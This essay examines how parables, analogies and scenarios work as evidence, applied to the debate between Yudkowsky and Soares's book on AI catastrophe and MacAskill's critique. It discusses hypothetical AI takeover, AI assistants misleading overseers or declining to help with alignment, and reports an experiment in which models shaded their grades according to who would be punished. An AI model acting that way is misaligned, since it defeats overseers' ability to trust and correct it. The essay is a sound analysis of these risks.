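# Parables and Analogies as Evidence in Arguments about AI Catastrophe

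## What an analogy, a parable or a story can establish

Writers who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or disempower humanity often argue through parables (short invented stories that make a general point), analogies with familiar cases, and scenarios (detailed invented accounts of how the future could unfold). The philosopher William MacAskill and others object that these are a poor substitute for argument. Defenders reply that these forms illustrate arguments, prove that certain things can happen, or supply evidence.

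Much of the recent dispute concerns one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes their thesis as the claim that AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth ends if they succeed. A reader who enjoyed the book's analogies complained in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* that it is "never completely clear how literally you're meant to take them". How literally to take an analogy depends on what its author is using it for.

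Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour or aims by hand. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the output, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. A high score does not show what the model will pursue off-distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in training. The feared result is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

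### The form of the argument

An analogical argument is an inference that because two things are alike in some respects, they are probably alike in a further one. It runs from a familiar case, the source, to an unfamiliar one, the target. An old example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry by the philosopher of science Paul Bartha. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued from life on Earth to life on other planets. Applied to Mars, his argument looks like this, with two facts that astronomers established only after his time, the planet's moons and its severe cold:

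| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | orbits the sun, turns on an axis, has a moon | orbits the sun, turns on an axis, has moons |
| Disanalogy | mild enough for open water | mostly far below freezing |
| Projected feature | supports life | may support life |

A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. Many differences don't, such as Mars having two moons and Earth one, which probably doesn't affect whether Mars, like Earth, has life.

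Reid claimed only that it was "not unreasonable" to think the planets have inhabitants. Later logicians disagreed about whether his argument supported even that. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive, because such a weak conclusion needs little support. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it, because people knew almost nothing about the planets and so could not say which properties mattered. Both applied rules of thumb that textbooks still print, but the rules supported opposite judgments of Reid's argument.

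Counting similarities does not settle such disagreements. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but we can't infer anything from this about where to find congruent line segments, because the shared formal properties have no bearing on flocking.

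In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) describes how people project features from one case onto another. Once a person has lined up the two cases, whatever belongs to their common structure in the source but is not yet present in the target carries over as a candidate inference. Gentner stresses that these inferences are not guaranteed to be correct and that the reasoner still has to evaluate them.

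### Tests of a good analogy

Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) distinguishes horizontal relations, which are the likenesses between source and target, from vertical relations, which are the links among features within one of them. Most later work depends on this distinction. For example, Earth and Mars are horizontally related in that both have moons, while any effect of a moon on its planet's habitability is a vertical relation.

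Hesse set three conditions:

1. The source and target share observable features.
2. In the source, those features stand in a causal relation to the feature that the reasoner wants to project, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target.
3. Nobody has shown that an essential property or causal relation of the source is absent from the target.

Physicists once made considerable progress by reasoning about heat as though it were a fluid. Then they found that heat is not conserved. Since conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, the analogy failed Hesse's third condition.

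Bartha considers her conditions too strict. Mathematicians argue by analogy about objects that nobody can observe. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He guessed that lightning, too, would be attracted by pointed metal, which was a good guess even though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this one.

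Bartha's replacement has two parts, which he calls prior association and potential for generalization. The first requires a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the projected one. The second requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy in the way. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which might suggest that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To assess this analogy, Bartha would take a proof of the result about rectangles, list its assumptions, and check whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions, rather than ask how much rectangles resemble boxes.

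This explains why a closer likeness can make a worse argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was. But cold makes life less likely, so the analogy gives more support to life on ancient Mars than on present-day Mars.

The same applies to comparisons with AI. A resemblance or difference matters only through its connection to the outcome in dispute. A writer can usually list many resemblances, but the length of the list proves little, and a critic who answers with an equally long list of differences has not done much better.

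Some philosophers want more than Bartha offers. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* faults his analysis for relying on a list of qualitative criteria. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortcoming. He thinks no list will ever be long enough, because what separates good analogies from bad ones is facts about the particular case, not a general form of inference.

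Norton's best example is Galileo. In 1610 Galileo saw, through his telescope, points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the bright region. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the sunrise in the same way, so he inferred that the moon had mountains, and he used the geometry of triangles to estimate that the highest was about four miles high. Norton argues that the Earth hardly matters to this inference, even though it looks like a textbook analogy. Galileo could have used a person's head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The inference depends on the fact that the moon's moving dark patches are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. The existence of mountains follows from that fact by deduction, and if the fact were in doubt, no resemblance between the moon and the Earth would help.

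Norton also gives many examples of failed analogies. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light, which is also a wave, does too, and posited an ether to carry it. The inference was wrong even though it drew on a real causal relation, since a medium does carry sound. Logic handbooks warn against "false analogy", but Norton observes that readers spot the false ones in the handbooks because they already know the answer. The warning would not have helped a physicist in 1850, so Norton advises investigating the target of the analogy.

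Bartha (2020) accepts that there is no universal logic of analogy but argues that Norton's account fits only cases where people can already see the fact that covers both source and target. Often that fact is what they are trying to establish. With Reid's planets, finding the warranting fact would mean finding out whether there is life there. Norton maintains in *Material Theory Responses* that whether the world is hospitable to a given inference is a factual matter, and that a schema cannot make it so.

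Bartha's complaint applies to most arguments about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because no such system exists yet to observe. Norton's advice still has some use, because people can study how training shapes the behaviour of present AI systems. Whether training will shape behaviour in the same way in much more capable systems is a narrower question than whether AI resembles some other dangerous thing.

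### Four jobs for a comparison

People use the same story for quite different purposes, and each purpose has its own standard of success.

One use of an analogy is to illustrate a claim. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot and which might later set hard. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes the passage, in which MacAskill says he relies on three main metaphors to illustrate the book's claims. An analogy is only an illustration if the argument still stands without it. Flaws in the analogy then do no damage to the argument, but for the same reason the analogy lends it no support. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger deliberately restates the point of Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between AI training and evolution without mentioning evolution.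 The restated argument must then be judged on its own premises.

A comparison can also prove that something is possible, though not how likely it is. One real case is enough. Birds, for example, prove that something heavier than air can fly. An invented case is weaker evidence, because a novelist can convincingly describe a perpetual-motion machine even though no such machine can exist. A story can therefore answer the objection "I can't imagine how that would happen", but it doesn't show that the events could really happen unless each step is possible, and readers need knowledge from outside the story to judge that.

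A comparison has to meet a much higher standard when it is used as inductive evidence for a prediction. Engineers have predicted stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, which is strong evidence because equations of the same form govern both. Reid's argument that other planets may be inhabited because they resemble Earth is weak evidence. We know much less in that case about how the shared features are connected to the predicted one.

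Last, a comparison can suggest a hypothesis to test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasm when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine was known to do. He conjectured that meperidine might also relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans confirmed this. The mouse tails justified running the tests, but the results were what gave others reason to believe him. Franklin likewise ended his list of likenesses with the words "Let the experiment be made." Darwin wrote in a letter of 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and that he would see whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts.

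Even an analogy used only to guide research steers people away from other possibilities. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, pictured atoms as tuning forks and searched the spectra of light for harmonic patterns, but quantum theory eventually explained the spectra in an entirely different way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between two senses of "plausible". A plausible claim may be one that has some degree of probability, or one that has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation, which doesn't imply any degree. Bartha warns that translating between the two senses is hard. In a debate about AI, someone who agrees that a comparison is worth taking seriously has not yet agreed to any probability, and the debate can go badly wrong if the other side thinks they have.

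Parables make it especially easy to slide from one use to another. In *The Perils of Parables*, the pseudonymous blogger cowtrix objects to posts that are mostly parable, with a short reflection at the end to supply the meaning. These posts take the reader from the story to the principle, and cowtrix would rather start from the principle. The objection identifies a risk that a reader who has already accepted how the story ends may never ask what independent reason there is to accept the principle. It does not show that any particular parable has a false moral.

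### Moral analogies and predictive ones

Some of the most successful invented cases in philosophy involve no prediction. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer imagined a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer then argued that people who could save a starving child far away by giving money are in the same position, since distance makes no moral difference.

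Singer uses the pond to test whether a person's judgements are consistent, so it is no objection that the pond is imaginary or that ponds do not cause famines. Someone who accepts a duty to rescue the child in the pond but denies a duty to relieve famine must identify a morally relevant difference between the two cases. City Journal's review of *What We Owe the Future* describes how the reasoning extends from space to time: if distance in miles is irrelevant, it is hard to see why distance in years should matter. The review also gives the objection that future people do not exist yet. Whether or not it succeeds, this is the right kind of reply because it is an attempt to identify a morally relevant difference.

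Courts also reason this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The customer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew of its defects. The courts based these decisions on whether the injured person had an opportunity to examine the product, not on any resemblance between ginger beer, lifts and cranes.

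An analogy can support a prediction only if the two cases share a cause, or if there is at least reason to expect that a correlation seen in one will hold in the other. Consistent views are not enough, because a person can have consistent views about every bridge ever built and still be wrong about whether the next one will fall.

Parables about AI often combine a moral argument with a factual one. For example, a story might describe a village whose elders let one family experiment with an explosive that nobody understands. It may persuade a reader that it is wrong to impose such a risk on neighbours who have not agreed to it, and this moral analogy does not depend on the village being real. But the story is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous in the way the explosive is, so a reader can fully accept its moral lesson and still think the danger from AI is remote.

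### Thought experiments and fiction

If an invented case can teach people something about the physical world, it is puzzling where the knowledge comes from, since nobody has made a new observation. The standard example is again Galileo's. Aristotle taught that heavier bodies fall faster. If he was right, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. These predictions contradict each other, and Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed.

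Norton, who also denies that analogies have a logic of their own, argues in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?* (1996) that thought experiments are arguments with picturesque details added. He maintains that a thought experiment can always be rewritten as an argument with its premises stated, and that it is exactly as trustworthy as that argument. James Robert Brown disagrees. In *The Laboratory of the Mind* (1991) he claims that a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, let people grasp a law of nature directly, much as some philosophers think mathematicians grasp facts about numbers.

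Tamar Gendler takes a position between them. In *Galileo and the Indispensability of Scientific Thought Experiment* (1998) she argues that rewriting Galileo's case as a list of premises loses part of its force. A committed Aristotelian could reject the written argument by denying a premise, for instance by insisting that two stones tied together have no single natural speed. Picturing the stones makes such denials hard to take seriously, because it leads people to draw on and reorganise practical knowledge of how objects behave that they have never put into words.

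Norton's strong reply to Brown is that for many vivid thought experiments, someone has built an equally vivid one with the opposite result. A faculty for perceiving laws should not give both answers, and people who want to know which thought experiment went wrong end up examining premises. Gendler's view survives this objection better, but the unspoken knowledge it relies on is only as good as the experience behind it. People have experience of handling stones but not of minds far more capable than their own, so when a parable about such a mind feels obviously right, the feeling may come from knowledge of people or from other stories.

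Philosophers disagree along similar lines about fiction. Jerome Stolnitz, in *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992), argued that the truths people claim to take from novels are banal once stated, and that the novel gives no evidence for them. One fictional family proves nothing about real ones, since the author could have written it differently. Martha Nussbaum, in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), argued that novels teach readers to notice what matters in a particular human situation. That could be true even if novels don't help anyone forecast. David Lewis, in a postscript to *Truth in Fiction*, suggested that a story might prove that something is possible, which is closer to the uses of stories considered here. If someone wonders whether a beggar could be dignified, a well-told story about one could settle it.

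Lewis's example works because the doubt is about whether two ideas are compatible, which readers can check as they read. Whether a computer could escape human control depends instead on engineering and on how institutions behave. Stolnitz's objection is strongest for this kind of question, because the author of a scenario chooses what the engineers overlook.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

For the inductive use of a comparison, there is a standard way to say how far evidence should move a belief. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

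posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those before the evidence and the posterior odds those after it. Suppose a person gives some hypothesis a probability of 30%. The odds are 30 to 70, or 3:7. Now evidence arrives that is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true, a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become 6:7, and the probability is 6/13, or about 46%. It is tempting to double 30% and say 60%, but the ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities.

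With the same evidence, someone who began at 1% ends at about 2%. Two people who agree completely on the strength of an analogy can therefore still disagree widely about the conclusion if they began with very different probabilities.

An invented parable usually has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the odds. A writer who believes that AI is dangerous can invent a story in which it is, whether or not the belief is true, so the story's existence is almost no evidence for the belief. Real source cases can be stronger evidence, provided that a similar outcome in the source is more likely if the hypothesis about the target is true. It therefore matters whether the source and the target share a cause.

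Adding analogies helps less than it may appear to. Two independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 each would raise the 30% to about 63%. But if both comparisons rest on the same assumption, such as that greater intelligence brings greater power, the second adds little to the first. The evidence is weaker still if a writer reports only the favourable comparisons. The formula also doesn't provide the ratio. Nobody has measured one for most of the comparisons in the AI debate, so a disputant who puts it at 2 is reporting a judgement about how the source and the target are connected.

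## MacAskill's objection to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves out a condition. In their full thesis, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, they argue that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" while our understanding of AI is anything like it is now.

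Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. They claim to know roughly how events would end, but not how they would unfold. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes this prediction as the "one easy call" in an otherwise unpredictable subject.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares argue

The book has three parts. The first, as Scott Alexander explains in his *Book Review*, makes the basic case that AI is dangerous. The second tells the story of an AI takeover, and the third calls for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence.

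Chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* open with parables, and the authors sometimes remind readers that the stories are parables. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes one opening that includes the aside "though of course nothing like this ever happened". The reviewer found that the parables often conveyed the point effectively but were needlessly self-referential.

After the parable, Yudkowsky and Soares state its lesson directly and add claims about AI that the story does not contain. In Chapter 4, for instance, they argue that the link between what developers train an AI to do and what it ends up wanting is complicated. They add that some complications are hard to spot or hard to patch, and that others would appear only after an AI had reflected on its aims, changed itself or built further AIs. They write that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, they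 would conclude only that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

An online supplement covers objections the book has no room for and adds new examples, including an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, any of which would have led it to paint the barn. Watching it paint does not reveal which preference it has, or what it would do if it became much more capable.

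### The stones in the nest

Chapter 5 opens with a parable about intelligent, bird-like aliens who care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests. The passage that follows it appears in the *IABIED misc discussion thread* on the forum LessWrong (IABIED stands for the book's title). In that passage, Yudkowsky and Soares write that most alien species would probably not choose a civilisation in which every home contained a large prime number of stones. They compare this to predicting that your next lottery ticket won't win. They similarly predict that most powerful AIs made by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of flourishing people.

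Restated without the story, the argument is roughly this:

1. What a mind most wants depends on the particular process that formed it.
2. Minds could want a vast number of different things, and a prime number of stones at home is only one of them.
3. Intelligence alone does not lead a mind to want that.
4. So most intelligent species would not choose homes with a prime number of stones.
5. For an AI trained by current methods, human flourishing is as unlikely a preference as prime-numbered nests are for an alien species.
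6. So most powerful AIs trained that way would not choose a future full of flourishing people.

The parable helps support the first three premises. A human reader quickly sees that the aliens' preference, however much it matters to them, is a peculiarity of their history, and then has to ask why human preferences should be any different. Like Singer's pond, the parable tests whether a person's judgements are consistent. It challenges anyone who is optimistic about AI because they think every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the value of human life.

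The story does not support premise 5 in the same way. The aliens in it did not make us, so nobody would expect us to share their taste. But people do make AI systems, train them on enormous amounts of human writing, and reward behaviour that people like. Suppose the aliens had built the other mind, given it everything their species ever wrote about nests, and rewarded it whenever it laid a prime number of stones. It might come to care about prime numbers, or about praise, or about nests that look correct to an inspector. It would no longer be easy to predict what it would care about.

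The lottery comparison has the same gap. We can safely predict that a ticket will lose because we know how many tickets there are and the draw favours none of them. Nobody has a list of the goals an AI could acquire, and developers design training to favour some over others. They may fail, but showing that they will requires evidence about how training works.

Yudkowsky and Soares do argue this in chapter 4. The parable about stones makes the consequences of premise 5 vivid for readers who were convinced by that chapter, but it gives readers who weren't convinced no new reason to accept the premise. Clara Collier seems to have been unconvinced. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of reviews, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, she objected that Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as obvious that flourishing people are not the most efficient way to satisfy strange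 alien purposes. Mowshowitz replied that it is obvious, and that he would "die on this hill".

The title's claim also needs a premise about why people would die, since an AI could prefer some other future and still leave them alive. Mowshowitz's version is that a sufficiently powerful AI would rearrange matter to suit its goal, and that the best arrangement is very unlikely to include humans. Transformer's reviewer asks why, in that case, humans keep monkeys around, and finds no compelling answer in the book. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post points out that a superintelligence would run on hardware that wears out and that only a huge human supply chain can replace. They write that people would care about ants if human consciousness ran on ant hills. An AI would therefore have a good reason not to kill people while it depends on them. That reason would weaken once machines could run the factories,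 though the commenter doubts they could ever do so completely.

### MacAskill's review

MacAskill posted a short review on X soon after the book came out. He wrote that he had hoped for a worldview with "meaningful updates in light of the latest developments in ML" (machine learning) and a serious response to criticism of the authors' older arguments, but found neither.

MacAskill's objection to the book's form was one of several points he made. In Mowshowitz's summary, MacAskill praised the analogies but criticised the fiction and parables as a distraction. Mowshowitz answered only "Okie dokie" to that criticism.

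MacAskill's praise and criticism are consistent because he seems to judge an analogy by what it is used for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution, which he calls a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of how training works. He also accepts that it shows training does not automatically produce the desired behaviour in situations unlike those it covered. But he rejects it as evidence of how hard alignment is, where alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend: "It's a bad analogy if you want to give a sense of alignment difficulty". He thinks developers have ways of shaping and inspecting a mind that evolution lacked.

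The rest of the review concerns matters that no parable could settle. MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, he argues, developers could put vast amounts of AI labour to work on alignment. They would align a system slightly weaker than a human-level AI, then use it to help align the next one, and so on. He also distinguishes imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment, since an AI can often fail to do what its users want without trying to seize power. He considers the proposed halt extremely unlikely, possibly harmful if governments implement it badly, and a distraction from more practical measures.

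Despite his objections, MacAskill does not dismiss the risk of misaligned AI takeover, which his review calls "enormously important". Still, Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, read the review as the work of an optimist who wanted governments to do nothing while companies raced ahead. Bensinger thought "enormously important" might be a polite way of describing a chance of one in 10,000.

MacAskill corrected him in a comment on Bensinger's essay, describing the risk as high but not extremely high and giving 1% to 40% as an example of the range he meant. He had said 1% to 10% on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, depending on what one counts. He recommended an "everything and the kitchen sink" response of many technical and political measures that would each help a little. These include ways of slowing an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI systems speed up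 AI research. MacAskill expects such a loop to produce three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. He gives a much larger explosion a 10% to 20% chance.

MacAskill conceded that he had badly worded his remark about regulating computing power. He also wrote that the option to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable, though he leaned slightly towards thinking faster progress now was good, partly because society would start paying attention sooner.

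In the same comment he said he was disappointed by the book, which he saw as its authors' chance to give the strongest version of their case. He knew they would have to simplify it, but "the arguments I read were worse than I expected". He added that he had not expected to find them very convincing.

### Whether stories replace premises

Several reviewers make a broader version of MacAskill's complaint. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) says that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theoretical arguments instead of evidence, and illustrate them with lengthy parables and analogies. Collier's *More Was Possible* describes "examples that don't quite make sense and premises that aren't fully explained". The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, calls the argument urgent but not well developed, and connects this with Yudkowsky's past writing fan fiction.

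Barnett and his colleagues grant that the parables illustrate arguments but object to the arguments themselves, so replacing every parable with plain prose would not satisfy them. Collier's remark about unexplained premises is closer to the charge that a story has taken the place of a defence.

Bensinger replies that the book does not rest on its analogies. Its main case that a race would not produce an aligned superintelligence, he says, also takes up chapters 10 and 11, and the authors discuss the companies' own plans at some length. His restatement of the central point without evolution has three steps:

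1. Training a mind to succeed tends to produce one with many internal drives, whose combined effect is success under the conditions of training.
2. Today's AI systems show signs of such conflicting drives, some of them very strange, even when companies try hard to train normal behaviour.
3. When companies fix a fault, they usually suppress the behaviour without understanding its cause, and the fault can return in new circumstances. For example, a restriction that holds in English may fail when the user switches to Portuguese.

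This argument is better than a parable because researchers can test the second and third claims by examining existing systems. The first claim is a generalisation that more evidence could strengthen or weaken. Bensinger also quotes a 2023 statement by OpenAI that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. OpenAI explained that its methods relied on human supervision, and that people would be unable to supervise a system much smarter than themselves.

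Even if all three claims are true, they show only that alignment is hard and that present methods do not address the underlying causes. MacAskill accepts much of that, but he disputes that the problem will still be unsolved after years of work with help from capable AI systems.

Bensinger expects such help with alignment research to amount to "basically none". The assistants might be as stumped as people are, visibly get nowhere, mislead everyone by being confidently wrong, or understand that helping is not in their interest. He thinks an AI too limited to notice its own misaligned preferences is probably too limited to do the research. This is the strongest part of his answer to MacAskill, because it addresses the period that MacAskill says the book skips. But it isn't conclusive, because a system could be excellent at checking proofs or finding patterns inside other models without having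 any settled aims to notice. Jeffrey Ladish, who defended the book against Collier's review, also suggests that AI systems short of strong superhuman ability might help with alignment, and thinks Yudkowsky underestimated how long they would be around.

Bensinger also answers the charge with new parables. In one, a ruler says that his general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. But there will still be a day when the general first has enough soldiers to succeed, and the ruler can learn little from tests before that day about how the general will behave after it.

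The parable of the general answers fairly well the claim that gradual progress is safe in itself. Anyone can check the reasoning, and it doesn't depend on facts about generals. But the story leaves out officers nearly as capable as the general who could watch him and report on him, and MacAskill expects them to make the difference. Such officers would greatly improve the ruler's position if they were loyal, but worsen it if they were secretly on the general's side. MacAskill and Bensinger disagree about whether the AI systems in the officers' place would be loyal, so each could give the story an ending that supports his own view.

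Bensinger also compares slower progress to a car going over a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. This comparison gives no such support to his argument, because it assumes that both falls are usually fatal. A reader who thinks slower progress would give researchers time to solve the problem will deny that it resembles going over a cliff.

Bensinger also applies the complaint about stories to the optimists. He recalls that people years ago debated whether a superintelligence could talk its way out of a sealed computer. Companies then connected their strongest systems to the internet as fast as they could. He thinks the hope that good AIs will restrain bad ones, or that AI will revolutionise alignment research in time, likewise exists only in stories about the future. This is a fair point, because MacAskill's scenario of each generation of AI helping to align the next needs evidence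 just as the book's takeover story does.

The charge is strongest when a critic names the missing premise. *Book Review*, published in the newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that training will tend to select for trying to achieve goals, because an AI that tries will score better on many tasks. But that supports goal-directed behaviour on the trained tasks more directly than it supports lasting wants that an AI carries into every situation.

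The same reviewer later reported an experiment by Anthropic in which models graded transcripts. When told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When told that a positive grade would lead to punishment, they gave positive grades 3% of the time. The reviewer thinks this suggests that models may be starting to want things, though they could also be imitating lenient human graders. Changing the consequences while keeping the task the same is still a far better way to study the missing premise than any parable about wanting.

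MacAskill's objection is right about particular steps in the book, such as the one from the aliens' nests to the preferences of a trained AI, but it doesn't describe the whole book, because some of the arguments don't depend on the stories.

### What a popular book can leave out

Some defenders think the critics wanted a different kind of book. Mowshowitz quotes James Miller, an academic who has written for newspapers, who says that the style suits the general public rather than LessWrong, and that this is both a good thing and a source of complaints. David Manheim adds that the book is deliberately non-technical and does not try to bring readers up to date on a decade of research.

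Some reviewers wanted more detail than a short book for people who know nothing about AI can supply. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer says he expected a detailed description of how modern AI systems work and why current safety efforts are likely to fail, but found "a completely abstract argument". Yudkowsky and Soares have put more of their answers to objections online.

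John Pressman agrees with most of the individual claims in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but objects to its tone, because he thinks a real and urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time". Mowshowitz replies that Pressman underestimates how hard it is to reach ordinary people who have never thought about the subject. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has serious criticisms of the book but considers its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience.

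The defence is weaker when the book omits a premise. Stating a premise takes one sentence, and non-technical readers need it at least as much as experts, who may be able to supply it from memory. The same applies to well-known objections. The Publishers Weekly reviewer called the book an urgent warning but found some parables and analogies less effective than others and complained that the authors present very few opposing viewpoints. Shlegeris similarly thinks they omit counterarguments that matter a great deal. An online supplement reduces this problem only for people who read it.

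MacAskill had already allowed for simplification when he called the arguments worse than he expected, so the defence answers him only if it shows that he allowed too little. A writer can also simplify an argument and still admit where it is weak. For instance, the book could have followed the nest parable with a sentence saying that people, unlike the aliens, get to train the other mind, and that chapter 4 gives reasons for thinking this won't be enough.

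### How literally to take the stories

The reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, who could not tell how literally to take the analogies, also says that Yudkowsky and Soares chose easy reading over precision, which leaves readers to guess at the argument. The reviewer enjoyed the book and thought it well written, so the complaint doesn't come from hostility.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reminds readers that a parable never happened, but they already knew that the aliens counting stones were fictional. They still need to know which features of the story are supposed to hold for AI. In the nest parable, one candidate is the uncontroversial claim that a mind's preferences depend on its history. Another is the controversial claim that a mind's preferences are unrelated to those of the people who want to influence it.

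Experienced readers also disagree about what the evolution analogy is meant to show. According to Bensinger, MacAskill treats it as an argument that humans will fail to align AI because evolution failed to align humans. Bensinger says its purpose is narrower, to illustrate that the link between a training target and a mind's final aims is complex by default. He adds that the analogy was historically important in helping researchers notice this, but that people who have the general argument don't need it as further evidence.

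Bensinger suggests that critics like MacAskill read the book with old misconceptions about MIRI's views, and that new readers don't have this trouble. The semi-outsider is a single counterexample. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, is more conciliatory in *Max Harms's Shortform*. He agrees with MacAskill that the evolution analogy is informative in some ways but of limited value, and that the differences are worth thinking hard about.

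Writing without parables can also mislead. Bensinger thought MacAskill opposed government monitoring of computing power and was calling for a race to superintelligence. MacAskill denied both, and it took a long exchange of comments and some numbers to clear up the misunderstanding. Readers of a parable usually have no such exchange with its author, which is a good reason to state the parable's intended use beside it. Of the complaints about the book's method, this one seems to have the least effective reply.

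### Whether the case supports the title

The most serious charge is that the book's arguments, even if sound, don't justify the confidence of its title. Suppose "everyone dies" means a probability of at least 95%. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts at 10% (odds of 1:9) would reach 95% (odds of 19:1) only if the book's evidence had a combined likelihood ratio of 171. A reader who starts at 40% would still need a ratio of 28.5. Invented parables contribute almost nothing to either ratio, so nearly all of the support must come from arguments and observations about AI.

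MacAskill's own percentages can't go directly into this calculation, because they estimate the overall risk of AI takeover, not the risk if somebody builds a superintelligence, which is what the book's title is about. Someone who thought nobody would build one for a century could fully accept the title and still think the overall risk is low.

Shlegeris identifies a related problem in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* often qualifies its thesis, for example by saying that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. At other times it states or implies the unqualified claim in its title. Shlegeris has considerable sympathy for the qualified claim but has "a huge problem" with switching between the two. Techniques may change greatly before anyone builds a superintelligence, so the unqualified claim needs a further argument that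 those changes won't be enough to prevent catastrophe. He considers the possible arguments for this dubious.

Other readers who take the danger seriously agree that the authors overstate it. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the book very favorably, says they are overconfident but thinks their arguments don't rely on this. Peter Wildeford finds their central claims overconfident but considers the book a much-needed warning. Michael Nielsen gave it five stars but saw significant holes in its central argument. Kraus (2025) titled his review for the legal site Lawfare *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

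The defenders' best reply is that critics often attack a stronger claim than the book makes. Collier, for example, argues that the case requires a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and that gradual progress would give humanity several attempts at alignment. Harms responds in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. According to Mowshowitz, Harms denies that a sudden leap is a key part of MIRI's case, and says the authors expect research on current AI to teach people a lot, but not nearly enough. Bensinger points out that in the book's own takeover story, AI progress stalls at about human level.

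Harms's clarification helps against Collier, but the argument still depends heavily on the word "enough". MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all the work people can do will be insufficient, including work done with AI assistance and in the extra time that safety measures provide. A commenter on the exchange asked the reverse, why people should be confident that the work will be sufficient. Each question is fair to ask of someone who claims confidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has more to prove because it claims that the work will be insufficient, while MacAskill, whose range runs up to 40%, doesn't claim that it will be sufficient.

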